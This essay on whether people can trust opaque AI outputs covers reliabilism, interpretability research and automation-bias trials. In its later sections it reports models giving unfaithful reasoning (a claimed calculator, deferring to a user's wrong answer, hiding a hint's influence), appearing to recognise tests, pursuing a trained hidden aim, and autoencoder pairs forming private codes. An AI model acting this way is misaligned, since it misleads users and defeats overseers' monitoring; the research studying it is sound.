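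Computational reliabilism applies this to computers. If a person believes a proposition because a reliable simulation produced it, her belief is justified, whether or not she can follow the simulation's steps. Goldman's version requires nothing more, because a process can justify a belief even if nobody has shown that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek also require that anyone who calls the process reliable be able to give reasons, and that those reasons themselves come from reliable methods. Their example is a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, which starts from a random distribution of residents. If the program that supplies the random numbers is faulty, the results are worthless, even if the rest works well. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

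They name four sources of reasons to trust a result. The first is verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations and that the results match observations. The second is robustness analysis, in which researchers build several different models of the same thing and look for results that all of them share. The third is a history of successes and failures. The fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself because it can be idiosyncratic.

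Durán has since extended the theory from simulations to other algorithms. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021), he and Karin Jongsma apply it to medicine. They argue that doctors have reason to believe a reliable algorithm's results even if the algorithm is not transparent, but that a justified belief about a patient does not by itself settle what the doctor should do.

Some of the four sources apply to neural networks better than others. A climate program can be verified against equations that physicists wrote beforehand, but the bank has no such equations for borrowers, so it can verify only the network's arithmetic. For robustness analysis, the bank could train ten networks of different designs and see whether they all forecast a loss near 1.5. But if all ten learned from the same faulty files, they might make the same mistake. The bank therefore has to rely mostly on comparing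 past outputs with what actually happened.

The formula for spot checks also applies to such a record, with test cases in place of steps. Three hundred correct outputs in a row are good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, and showing that it is lower still takes proportionally more tests. Testing outputs has an advantage over checking steps, because nobody has to look inside the network. But the calculation assumes that the bank draws its tests at random from the same kind of cases it will meet later.

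### When the record does not carry over

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) describes a case in which that assumption failed. The engineers of the Ariane 5 rocket reused navigation software that had worked on every relevant occasion with its predecessor, Ariane 4. But the new rocket flew a different path, and when the program converted a number produced by its horizontal velocity, the number was too large for the space reserved for it. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. Statistics about Ariane 4 could not have revealed the problem, but an engineer who examined the conversion step with the new flight path in mind could have found it.

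With a neural network, it is harder to know which changes matter. Durán recalls a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Such a program can build up an excellent record on photographs like those it was trained on, and then mistake a husky in snow for a wolf. Someone who judges it by its record has no particular reason to test that case, because a person would never think of snow as relevant.

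Humphreys raised a different difficulty in 2020. Suppose a program for identifying suspects from their faces has been right thousands of times, and then places an innocent person at the scene of a crime. One mistake hardly changes its accuracy rate, but Humphreys argued that it can still be a reason to stop calling the program reliable, because the seriousness of errors matters as well as their number. Durán considers this a serious challenge. He replies that such errors occur when one of the reasons for calling the program reliable was inadequate, incorrect or missing, and he looks for conditions under which people should suspend or revise their judgement before an error forces them to.

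This seems the right place to look, but it makes the theory more demanding than "trust what has worked", because noticing that a reason is missing requires some idea of how the program could fail. *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado 2024) similarly argues that without some basic information about a program's inner workings, people cannot tell where errors are likely to come from. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt 2026) adopts this point.

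Schmidt and Blatt make two further amendments. First, they hold that "reliable" describes the person and the computer together. Suppose a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%". An inexperienced police officer concludes that there is certainly a door, while somebody who knows how the system arrives at such percentages is more careful. The same output can therefore lead to a reliable belief in one of them and an unreliable one in the other. Second, they argue that the required rate of true beliefs rises with the stakes. A map of radiation in a suspected bomb laboratory has to be right far more often than a film recommendation. If they are right, no record can establish that a system is reliable for every user and purpose, and a hospital cannot simply adopt a figure that satisfied a research group.

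### Who vouches for the result

A scientist who uses a microscope without understanding its optics relies on people who do. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, bases her objection on this dependence. She follows philosophers who distinguish trust from mere reliance. A person can rely on a rope and be disappointed when it breaks, but only someone who could have acted otherwise can betray a person's trust. Modern scientists need trust in this fuller sense because they cannot recheck most of what their colleagues contribute. When they use an instrument, they trust its designers, who understand it and can answer for it.

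According to Koskinen, an opaque neural network breaks this chain because even its developers don't fully understand how it works and no one can take informed responsibility for it. She agrees that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use such systems, but she objects that they explain only when it is reasonable to rely on a system, not whom the scientists are trusting.

Her argument assumes that a person must fully understand something to vouch for it, which seems too strong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. In that time, people could still run trials, report side effects and answer for the advice they gave. Schmidt and Blatt propose something similar for computational systems. Most users cannot assess reliability themselves, so they need independent certifiers, who would examine the system together with the people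 who use it. Developers would give the certifiers a list of the main components, design choices and expected problems.

Part of Koskinen's objection survives this answer. Instruments have value judgements built into them, such as how many false alarms to accept for each tumour found. A certifier can vouch for the overall balance, which she can measure. Training may also have struck a different balance for some group of patients whom nobody thought to examine separately, and then no one made that choice or knows about it. (Whether somebody is to blame for the harm is a further question.)

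### Instruments and human minds

People used thermometers long before they had a theory of heat, so comparing neural networks with instruments is often meant to reassure. But checking a thermometer at a few temperatures also supports its readings at others. The maker marks the liquid's level in melting ice and in boiling water, then divides the distance into a hundred equal parts. These two checks are enough because the liquid expands almost evenly.

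No comparable theory predicts how a network will behave between its test cases. Koskinen describes a 2018 experiment in which Tom Brown and his colleagues designed a small, round, colourful patch that anyone could print and place in a scene. Image classifiers then labelled the picture a toaster, whatever else was in it, although their good results on ordinary photographs had given no reason to expect this.

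Human judgement may be the fairer comparison, because it is often what a network replaces. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnea all happened to have bushy eyebrows. She now gives the same diagnosis to Eric, who has bushy eyebrows and trouble breathing at night. Eric suspects that she based it on his eyebrows. Mary cannot confirm or rule this out by introspection, which is known to be unreliable, and she may no longer remember the patients from whom she learned the association. A network's calculations are all explicit, and a developer can store its training history. Søgaard concludes that networks are in practice less opaque than people.

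This is convincing as a claim about access. An investigator can give a network the same patient record a thousand times, changing only the eyebrows, but she cannot make Mary forget Eric and meet him again. Whether a network's diagnosis deserves more belief than a doctor's still depends on how often each is right and on what people can expect from each in an unusual case. Doctors share most of their background knowledge with their patients, so nobody needs to test whether Mary would mistake a printed patch for a toaster. When Mary is wrong, her colleagues may still be right, but a hospital chain that installs one network gets the same error everywhere.

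Whether a person or a neural network makes a diagnosis, someone has to check that it is right. How hard a result is to check depends mostly on what kind of result it is.

### Results that people can check without the steps

Suppose a network gives 89 and 97 as the factors of 8,633. Finding the factors takes some work, but anyone can confirm them with one multiplication. That check works whether the network used a sound method or made a lucky guess, so nobody needs to know its steps or how often it has been right before.

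Mathematical proofs can have this property on a much larger scale. Lean is a programming language in which people or language models can write proofs so exactly that a small program can check whether every step follows from the previous ones. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. Nobody can follow the calculations the model used to write them, but nobody needs to in order to trust a theorem with a Lean proof, because the checker would reject an invalid step from any author.

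A person still has to read the theorem. If someone defines "prime" so that no number qualifies, they can prove anything about every prime, and Lean will accept the proof. Checking that the definitions mean what mathematicians take them to mean is usually far less work than checking the proof, but a machine can't do all of it. An accepted proof also doesn't provide the understanding that Thurston thought mathematicians wanted.

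OpenAI says that the results in manuscripts without a Lean proof could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Mathematicians can check these manuscripts as they check any other paper, by going through the written argument, which is separate from the steps inside the model. That takes expert time, and a model can produce manuscripts faster than referees can read them.

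Forecasters have to wait until the next day to check a weather forecast, but they can then check every forecast, good or bad. They therefore quickly build up the kind of record that computational reliabilism requires.

A forecast that a prisoner will reoffend if a court releases him contains no argument for a person or a machine to check. If it gives a probability of 30%, neither outcome in his case can refute it. Only the results for a large group can show whether about 30 in every 100 people with this score reoffend. Even then, the records normally show who was arrested or convicted, and Creel's example explains why that may differ from who committed a crime.

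As with refused loans, the greatest difficulty is that the forecast affects which outcomes anyone will see. In an invented example, a program assesses 1,000 prisoners, the courts keep the 400 with the highest scores in prison, and 90 of the 600 they release (15%) reoffend. If 240 of the other 400 would have reoffended, the program picked out a much more dangerous group. If only 60 would have, which is also 15%, it did no better than choosing at random. The record would be the same in both cases, and running the program again or proving that it ran correctly would not show which was true.

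Researchers can sometimes recover part of what is missing. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, the lenient judges will release some people whom the strict ones would have held, and how these people behave afterward is evidence about others like them. Their behavior provides no direct evidence about prisoners whom every judge would hold.

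## What experiments inside networks recover of their steps

Nobody can test the forecast about the applicant against an outcome, because she never got the loan, but someone could look inside the network to see how it produced the forecast. The developer can record every intermediate value of a forward pass but would still have to discover what the values represent. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a 2025 post, researchers at Anthropic write that they do not understand how their models do most of what they do.

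A common shortcut ignores the intermediate values and scores each input by its influence on the output. In the loan network, different ways of measuring that influence give different scores. The applicant earns 1 and owes 2, and a small change in her debts would leave her forecast at 1.5, so a score based on small changes gives her debts 0. Removing the debts lowers the forecast to 1, so a score based on removal gives them 0.5. Shapley values, the basis of the widely used SHAP method, start from a reference case, add the inputs in every possible order and average each input's effects. With a reference case of no income and no debts, her income gets 1.25 and her debts get 0.25. With a reference borrower who earns 1 and owes 1, her debts get 0. All these scores are correct, but she couldn't use any of them to work out how far her debts would have to fall for her to get the loan. Scores for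 larger networks have further problems. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and his colleagues tested methods that highlight the important parts of a picture, and some produced nearly the same highlights after the researchers had replaced the trained weights with random numbers.

### A readable stand-in for the model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They drew simplified diagrams, which they call attribution graphs, of the intermediate steps that lead to one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to draw these graphs.

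A language model has layers of neurons between its attention layers. These neurons are hidden values, like the two in the loan network. The first obstacle is that they are unreadable, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network, the replacement model, to reproduce the results of these layers using more readable units, which they call features. Training penalised the replacement model for deviating from the original and for having many features active at once. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for an average token. Because so few are active at a time, a feature often stands for one recognisable thing. To label a feature, a researcher reads passages in which it is strongly active, and if they are all about Texas, she calls it "Texas".

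The copy has a normalised error of 21.7%, where zero would be a perfect match. For each prompt, the researchers add error nodes, which are correction terms for whatever the features missed. With these corrections, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the error nodes. The researchers also copy the original's attention patterns (which earlier tokens it draws on) without explaining how those patterns arose.

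With all this held fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is its activity times a weight, and the effects add up, as they do at the output of the loan network. A graph of these effects can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. A program removes the points and arrows that matter least for the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the points and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows may still remain. The researchers then group features with related meanings by hand and draw a diagram with one box per group.

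This diagram describes the replacement model, which might reach the same output as the original by different steps. The shortcut "1.5 times income", for example, gives the applicant the same forecast as the loan network. But setting the second hidden value to zero in the loan network raises her forecast from 1.5 to 2, and nothing in the formula corresponds to that change. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing values inside the original model.

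### From Dallas to Austin

Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might have identified the state first, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that promotes naming a capital. This group and the Texas features together promote "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

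The researchers then suppressed groups of features in the original model, one group at a time, by pushing their activations below zero. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas features became less active, the group for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model produced words that were not capitals. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

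Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat this test as the best standard available because the explanation could have failed it. If the Texas features had merely accompanied the answer, the swap would have left "Austin" in place. They add that the test is not fully independent of the replacement model, since the manipulated features come from that model. The size of the changes is another reason for care, because features are never below zero in ordinary use, and the researchers sometimes had to make larger changes to alter the answer when they swapped in places that were not US states.

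Even so, it is hard to explain the answer "Sacramento" without an intermediate step that represents the state. The experiment shows that such a step exists and affects the output. It is less clear how much the step contributes compared with the direct connection, or whether the model takes the same step for every city.

The same study found evidence of planning in rhymes, and the researchers tested how general it was. Haiku continued a line that ends in "grab it" with one that ends in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers planted a different final word at the line break in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the replacement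 model may have missed the planning.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published mainly the successes, and they think even those captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A successful graph can therefore establish that one step mattered, but it does not fully explain the output.

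Some of the failures result from copying the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended and offered it 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that was active just after that letter in the question. It doesn't show how the model picked out 1945.

Error nodes can hide just as much. When the researchers disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled letters and odd capitals, the model refused it. Almost everything in the graph for the disguised words was error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal. A graph also contains only active features, although the output can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer by default, and familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model invented an answer about somebody requires knowing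 why these features were inactive.

The labels are also uncertain. In their work on sums, the researchers thought a feature marked any total ending in 5, when it actually marked the addition of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They could correct this mistake because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can test every possible case for a feature labelled "harmful request". The replacement model's predictions also get worse with distance from an intervention. After one layer, its changes pointed in much the same direction as those in the original model (a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers.

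Each graph also takes a good deal of skilled work, which is feasible for a developer studying a few important cases but not for a bank that had to explain every refusal. If the bank's cases were like the prompts in this study, it would have no satisfying explanation for three out of four of them.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Other researchers look for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. They often search for a small part that still does the task when they switch off the rest, and call that part the mechanism. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a task has only one such part.

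Researchers tested GPT-2, an early language model, on a standard task in which, for example, it should rank "Anna" above "Tom" as the next word after "Anna and Tom went home, and Tom gave the keys to". They used a program to search for a circuit, a small set of connections between the model's parts that performs the task accurately. They then ran the search again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. The first circuit has 1,158 connections and the second 1,289, each less than 4% of the total. With all other connections switched off, each circuit ranked the right name higher every time. The two circuits share 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that belong to at least one of them, which is close to what one would expect by chance.

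The researchers then found 20 good circuits, and the more they found, the less all of them had in common. One circuit had only three connections, and when they ruled out any one of the three, the search still found a good circuit elsewhere. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit found in this way is one valid explanation among many.

Their own figures also allow a more sceptical reading. When they removed the first circuit and left everything else running, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The second circuit can do the task alone, but it did not take over, even though 1,193 of its 1,289 connections remained. The 96 missing connections may have been essential, or the rest of the network may have interfered. Either way, a circuit that can do the task alone need not be what the whole network uses. The Dallas experiment is less open to this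 objection because the researchers left the rest of the model in place.

Whether two networks share a circuit can depend on how they are compared. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models with about 416 million parameters to choose the next step in short Lean proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. The two models' circuits overlapped little when compared by groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than random selections would, but they overlapped a great deal when compared by the ten highest-scoring attention heads. However, many heads had equal scores, and the program always broke ties in the same way. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap between heads fell sharply.

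This doesn't make circuits arbitrary. When Sheng and Fu switched off the components found only in the circuits for multi-rule proofs in one of the sparse models, accuracy on those proofs fell, but accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed largely the same. They also cite Tigges and colleagues, who found that a network's general method and the types of component involved can persist through training and across model sizes even when individual heads change. It therefore seems safer to claim that Haiku represents the state as a step towards naming the capital than that it does so through these particular features. The main search for rival circuits used GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, so it doesn't show how many a search would find in a model like Haiku.

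### Asking the model how it did it

If a language model could accurately report its own steps, most of this work would be unnecessary. Lindsey and colleagues compared Haiku's report of how it added 36 and 59 with the corresponding graph. According to the graph, Haiku works along two paths at once. One estimates the total by combining something near 36 and something near 60 into something near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

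The network did not use the school method, though that method is correct and anyone can use it to confirm the result. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them through a separate process, the adjustment of its weights. The network also uses some of its parts in ways that no textbook explanation would mention. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

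Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is known as a chain of thought. This differs from an explanation after the fact, because the model takes in its own text as it continues and the answer can depend on what it has written. The text may still misrepresent how the model got there. When Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the root of 64, as its reasoning said. It could not compute the cosine of 23,423 directly. In one answer it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph contained no sign of a calculation. (The researchers grant that they might have missed one.)

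In a third case, the problem required multiplying this cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku's reasoning gave the cosine as 0.8, and the graph traces this figure to dividing the user's 4 by 5. The true value is about 0.76. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the reasoning changed to reach the new one, whereas in the square-root problem a wrong suggestion did not change the result. The researchers had suspected what they would find, so this was easier than an audit in which nobody knows where to look. The graph also did not show why the model relied on the user's answer, because that depended on attention.

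In another experiment at Anthropic in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledges what influenced their answers, without looking inside the models. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

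These rates may not carry over to other tasks or later models. A model needs no intermediate steps to follow a hint, so it can use the hint without mentioning it in its reasoning. When a problem is too long for a single forward pass, the model has to write down intermediate results to use them later, so they are harder to leave out. Still, the experiment shows that a loan officer who sees no mention of an improper consideration in a model's reasoning cannot conclude that it played no part.

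### Putting internal values into words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of a language model to translate its internal values into English and back. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives the list of values at one token in one layer and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the values from this text alone. Training adjusts both copies to bring the estimates as close to the original values as possible.

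If guessing the average values every time gives a squared error of 10 and the reconstructor reduces it to 3, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The pairs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A pair can score well even if the text is false or unreadable. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on ordinary summaries, then penalised it for drifting too far from its initial way of writing.

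The method can reveal things that nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbaliser's texts kept mentioning Russian long before the first Russian word of the answer, even when nothing in the question suggested it. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The texts can also pass a test like the Dallas swap. In a text about the rabbit rhyme, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made similar changes to related words. The reconstructor turned both versions into values, and the researchers added the difference to the model's own values. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

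Anthropic has used the method to look for signs that a model is treating a task as a test when its output doesn't mention one, because a model might behave well only when it is being watched. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the texts for Claude showed such signs 16% of the time in a test of whether it would do damage while writing code, and on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations that users had released for training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a rate above 5% in 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of those ten the model's output never mentioned being tested.

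To get these rates, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the 50 texts referred to a test. Sampling more tokens could only have raised the rates. In a test about blackmail, the method found awareness less often than it appeared in the model's written reasoning, apparently because the sample tended to miss the relevant passage. The researchers therefore recommend using the rates to compare tests, not to measure how strongly a model suspects it is being tested.

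Nobody can compare the texts with what the model "really" believes, so the researchers checked whether the rates moved as expected. When they rewrote test questions to look more like everyday requests, the rates fell or stayed the same. When they pushed the internal values in a direction associated with being tested, the rates rose. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. But a state that represents artificial wording or the layout of a benchmark would respond in the same way, so they think the checks do not show that the model believes it is being tested.

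Many of the verbaliser's sentences are false. In a text about the rabbit rhyme, it quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstruction improved. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were right more often than isolated ones. A reader can catch a false quotation by checking the prompt, but has no original text against which to check a claim about the model's reasoning.

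A false sentence can even help the reconstructor. If the verbaliser mentions a certain king whenever a passage is about Korean history, the reconstructor can learn that the king stands for Korean history, whether or not the passage mentions him. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), a study in an artificial setting where the true contents were known, describes pairs of verbalisers and reconstructors that consistently developed private codes of this sort.

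Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in their own pairs, since paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French hardly lowered the score. This is reassuring about codes that depend on word choice, but not about codes in the content, because a paraphrase would still include the king.

Studies of pairs for open models support the suspicion that the texts identify internal values better than they describe them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Anurin found such pairs largely summarise the input and rely heavily on invented quotations. Chalnev tested a closely related method and found that the texts identified the right set of values among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers were better at sorting the same values into categories.

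The verbaliser's texts still contain useful information. Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue a hidden aim and had an automated auditor look for it without access to the training data. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of its attempts with the texts, compared with less than 3% with other tools. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age group, a writer's native language or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better with the verbaliser's texts than with the document itself. But after the first hundred rounds of training, results on some tests declined while the reconstruction kept improving.

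One of Bazzani and Mossing's tests comes close to what the loan applicant wants to know. They gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then one more with the square beside a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square and ran it again to see whether the answer changed. Another model then read the verbaliser's text and tried to tell whether the square had caused the mistake. Its results improved early in training and then levelled off, and better versions of the method made no difference.

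Bazzani and Mossing also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues, who tried several ways of reading internal values, including this one. None was better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The internal values may hold little information about what the model would have done with a different input. Running the model again with that input shows this directly, which is how Bazzani and Mossing knew whether the square had mattered. The bank can do the same for the applicant. If it enters smaller and smaller debts until the forecast falls to 1.2, it will arrive at 0.4 without reading any internal values.

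## Whether people notice when an AI output is wrong

The bank can rerun its network with smaller debts to find out what would have changed the applicant's forecast, but this doesn't show whether the forecast is wrong. The usual safeguard is an employee who looks at each output and can overrule it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of effective oversight, each harder than the last. The employee may take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. She may detect and override individual errors. Or she may override the errors and accept everything else so reliably that she and the system together do better than either would alone. Researchers can test the last two in controlled experiments, where they know which outputs are wrong.

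### Measuring how people use advice

In the standard experiment, participants judge cases whose answers the researchers know. They judge some cases alone, some with correct advice from an AI system, and some with advice that the researchers have falsified. The difference in accuracy between working alone and working with falsified advice shows how much harm wrong advice does. Many studies leave out the cases that people judge alone, which makes their results harder to interpret.

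The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result from this bias. People may follow incorrect advice or miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

If participants write down their own answer before they see the AI's advice, researchers can also see who changed their mind. A person over-relies on the AI if she gives up a right answer for wrong advice, and under-relies on it if she keeps a wrong answer despite correct advice. If her first answer matches the advice, nobody can tell how much she relied on the AI, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out.

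Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used this method with 46 doctors in dermatology from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer of CORA, a language model that searches medical literature and cites its sources, and could revise their own. The researchers planted no errors, because CORA made enough of its own. Scaled down from 736 decisions to 100 and rounded to whole cases, the results were as follows:

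| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 63 |
| Right | Wrong | 7 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 23 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 |
| All cases | | 100 | 82 |

With CORA, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 did worse. But CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctors had been right in 48 of these by themselves and were right in only 31 after seeing CORA's answer, so their accuracy fell from 52% to 34%. In the other 644 decisions, it rose from 73% to 90%. The gains far outweighed the losses because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong.

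By the same counts, the doctors gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong advice 17 times, but kept a wrong answer against its correct advice 61 times. CORA alone would have been right 87.5% of the time, more often than the doctors were with its help.

### Doctors who received faulty advice

Averages like these depend on how often the AI is wrong. Researchers fixed that rate in advance in a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half the doctors could consult the original recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult versions into which the researchers had put serious errors for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians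 Wrong* notes that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the recommendations.

Reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given the original recommendations averaged 84.9% and those given the falsified ones averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These figures cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the adjusted difference in reasoning scores on the falsified ones must have been about 28 points.

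The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT. Part of the gap may therefore exist because doctors given falsified recommendations lacked useful help, rather than because they were misled. A doctor who ignored a false recommendation but couldn't find the diagnosis alone would count against her group just like one who believed it.

The same difficulty affects the best-known earlier experiment, which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists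 rated correctly.

| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even inexperienced radiologists would probably rate more than one mammogram in five correctly without any suggestion, so most of this drop probably comes from the wrong advice. All three groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, and a hospital that looked only at those results might conclude that experience no longer matters. With wrong suggestions, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still in fewer than half of the cases.

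A trial by Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues, also from 2023, did measure how people perform alone. It had 572 participants, all clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Each saw nine descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and judged which of three diagnoses applied. Without AI they were right 73.0% of the time, as McKnight's Senior Living reported. An ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a model the researchers had deliberately given a systematic bias lowered it by 11.3 points. The loss cannot be due to a lack of help, since the clinicians did better with no advice.

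People may miss an AI system's errors partly because they look less closely at the evidence. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the share of cancers that readers detected fell from a median of 71% to 39% when the AI system had overlooked the cancer. The readers also looked at the relevant places less often and for less time. A reviewer who works this way takes in less of the evidence she needs to check the AI system's advice.

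People are also misled by other people. In an earlier experiment by Susanne Gaube and her colleagues, humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it had. So at least part of what researchers call automation bias may be a more general readiness to accept advice.

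### Whether the pair does better than the better partner

Instead of having an employee review its network's forecasts, a bank could let either the network or the employee decide alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 to compare human-AI pairs with humans alone and with AI alone. To make different tasks comparable, they expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores, measured in standard deviations of the individual scores.

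On average, people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.64), but a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The pair did better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

One experiment in the analysis compared people, an AI, and the two together on two tasks. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's advice. If so, an organisation that adopts AI because it outperforms the staff will have reviewers who are less able to recognise its errors.

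The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same three researchers published an update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but a person and an AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35).

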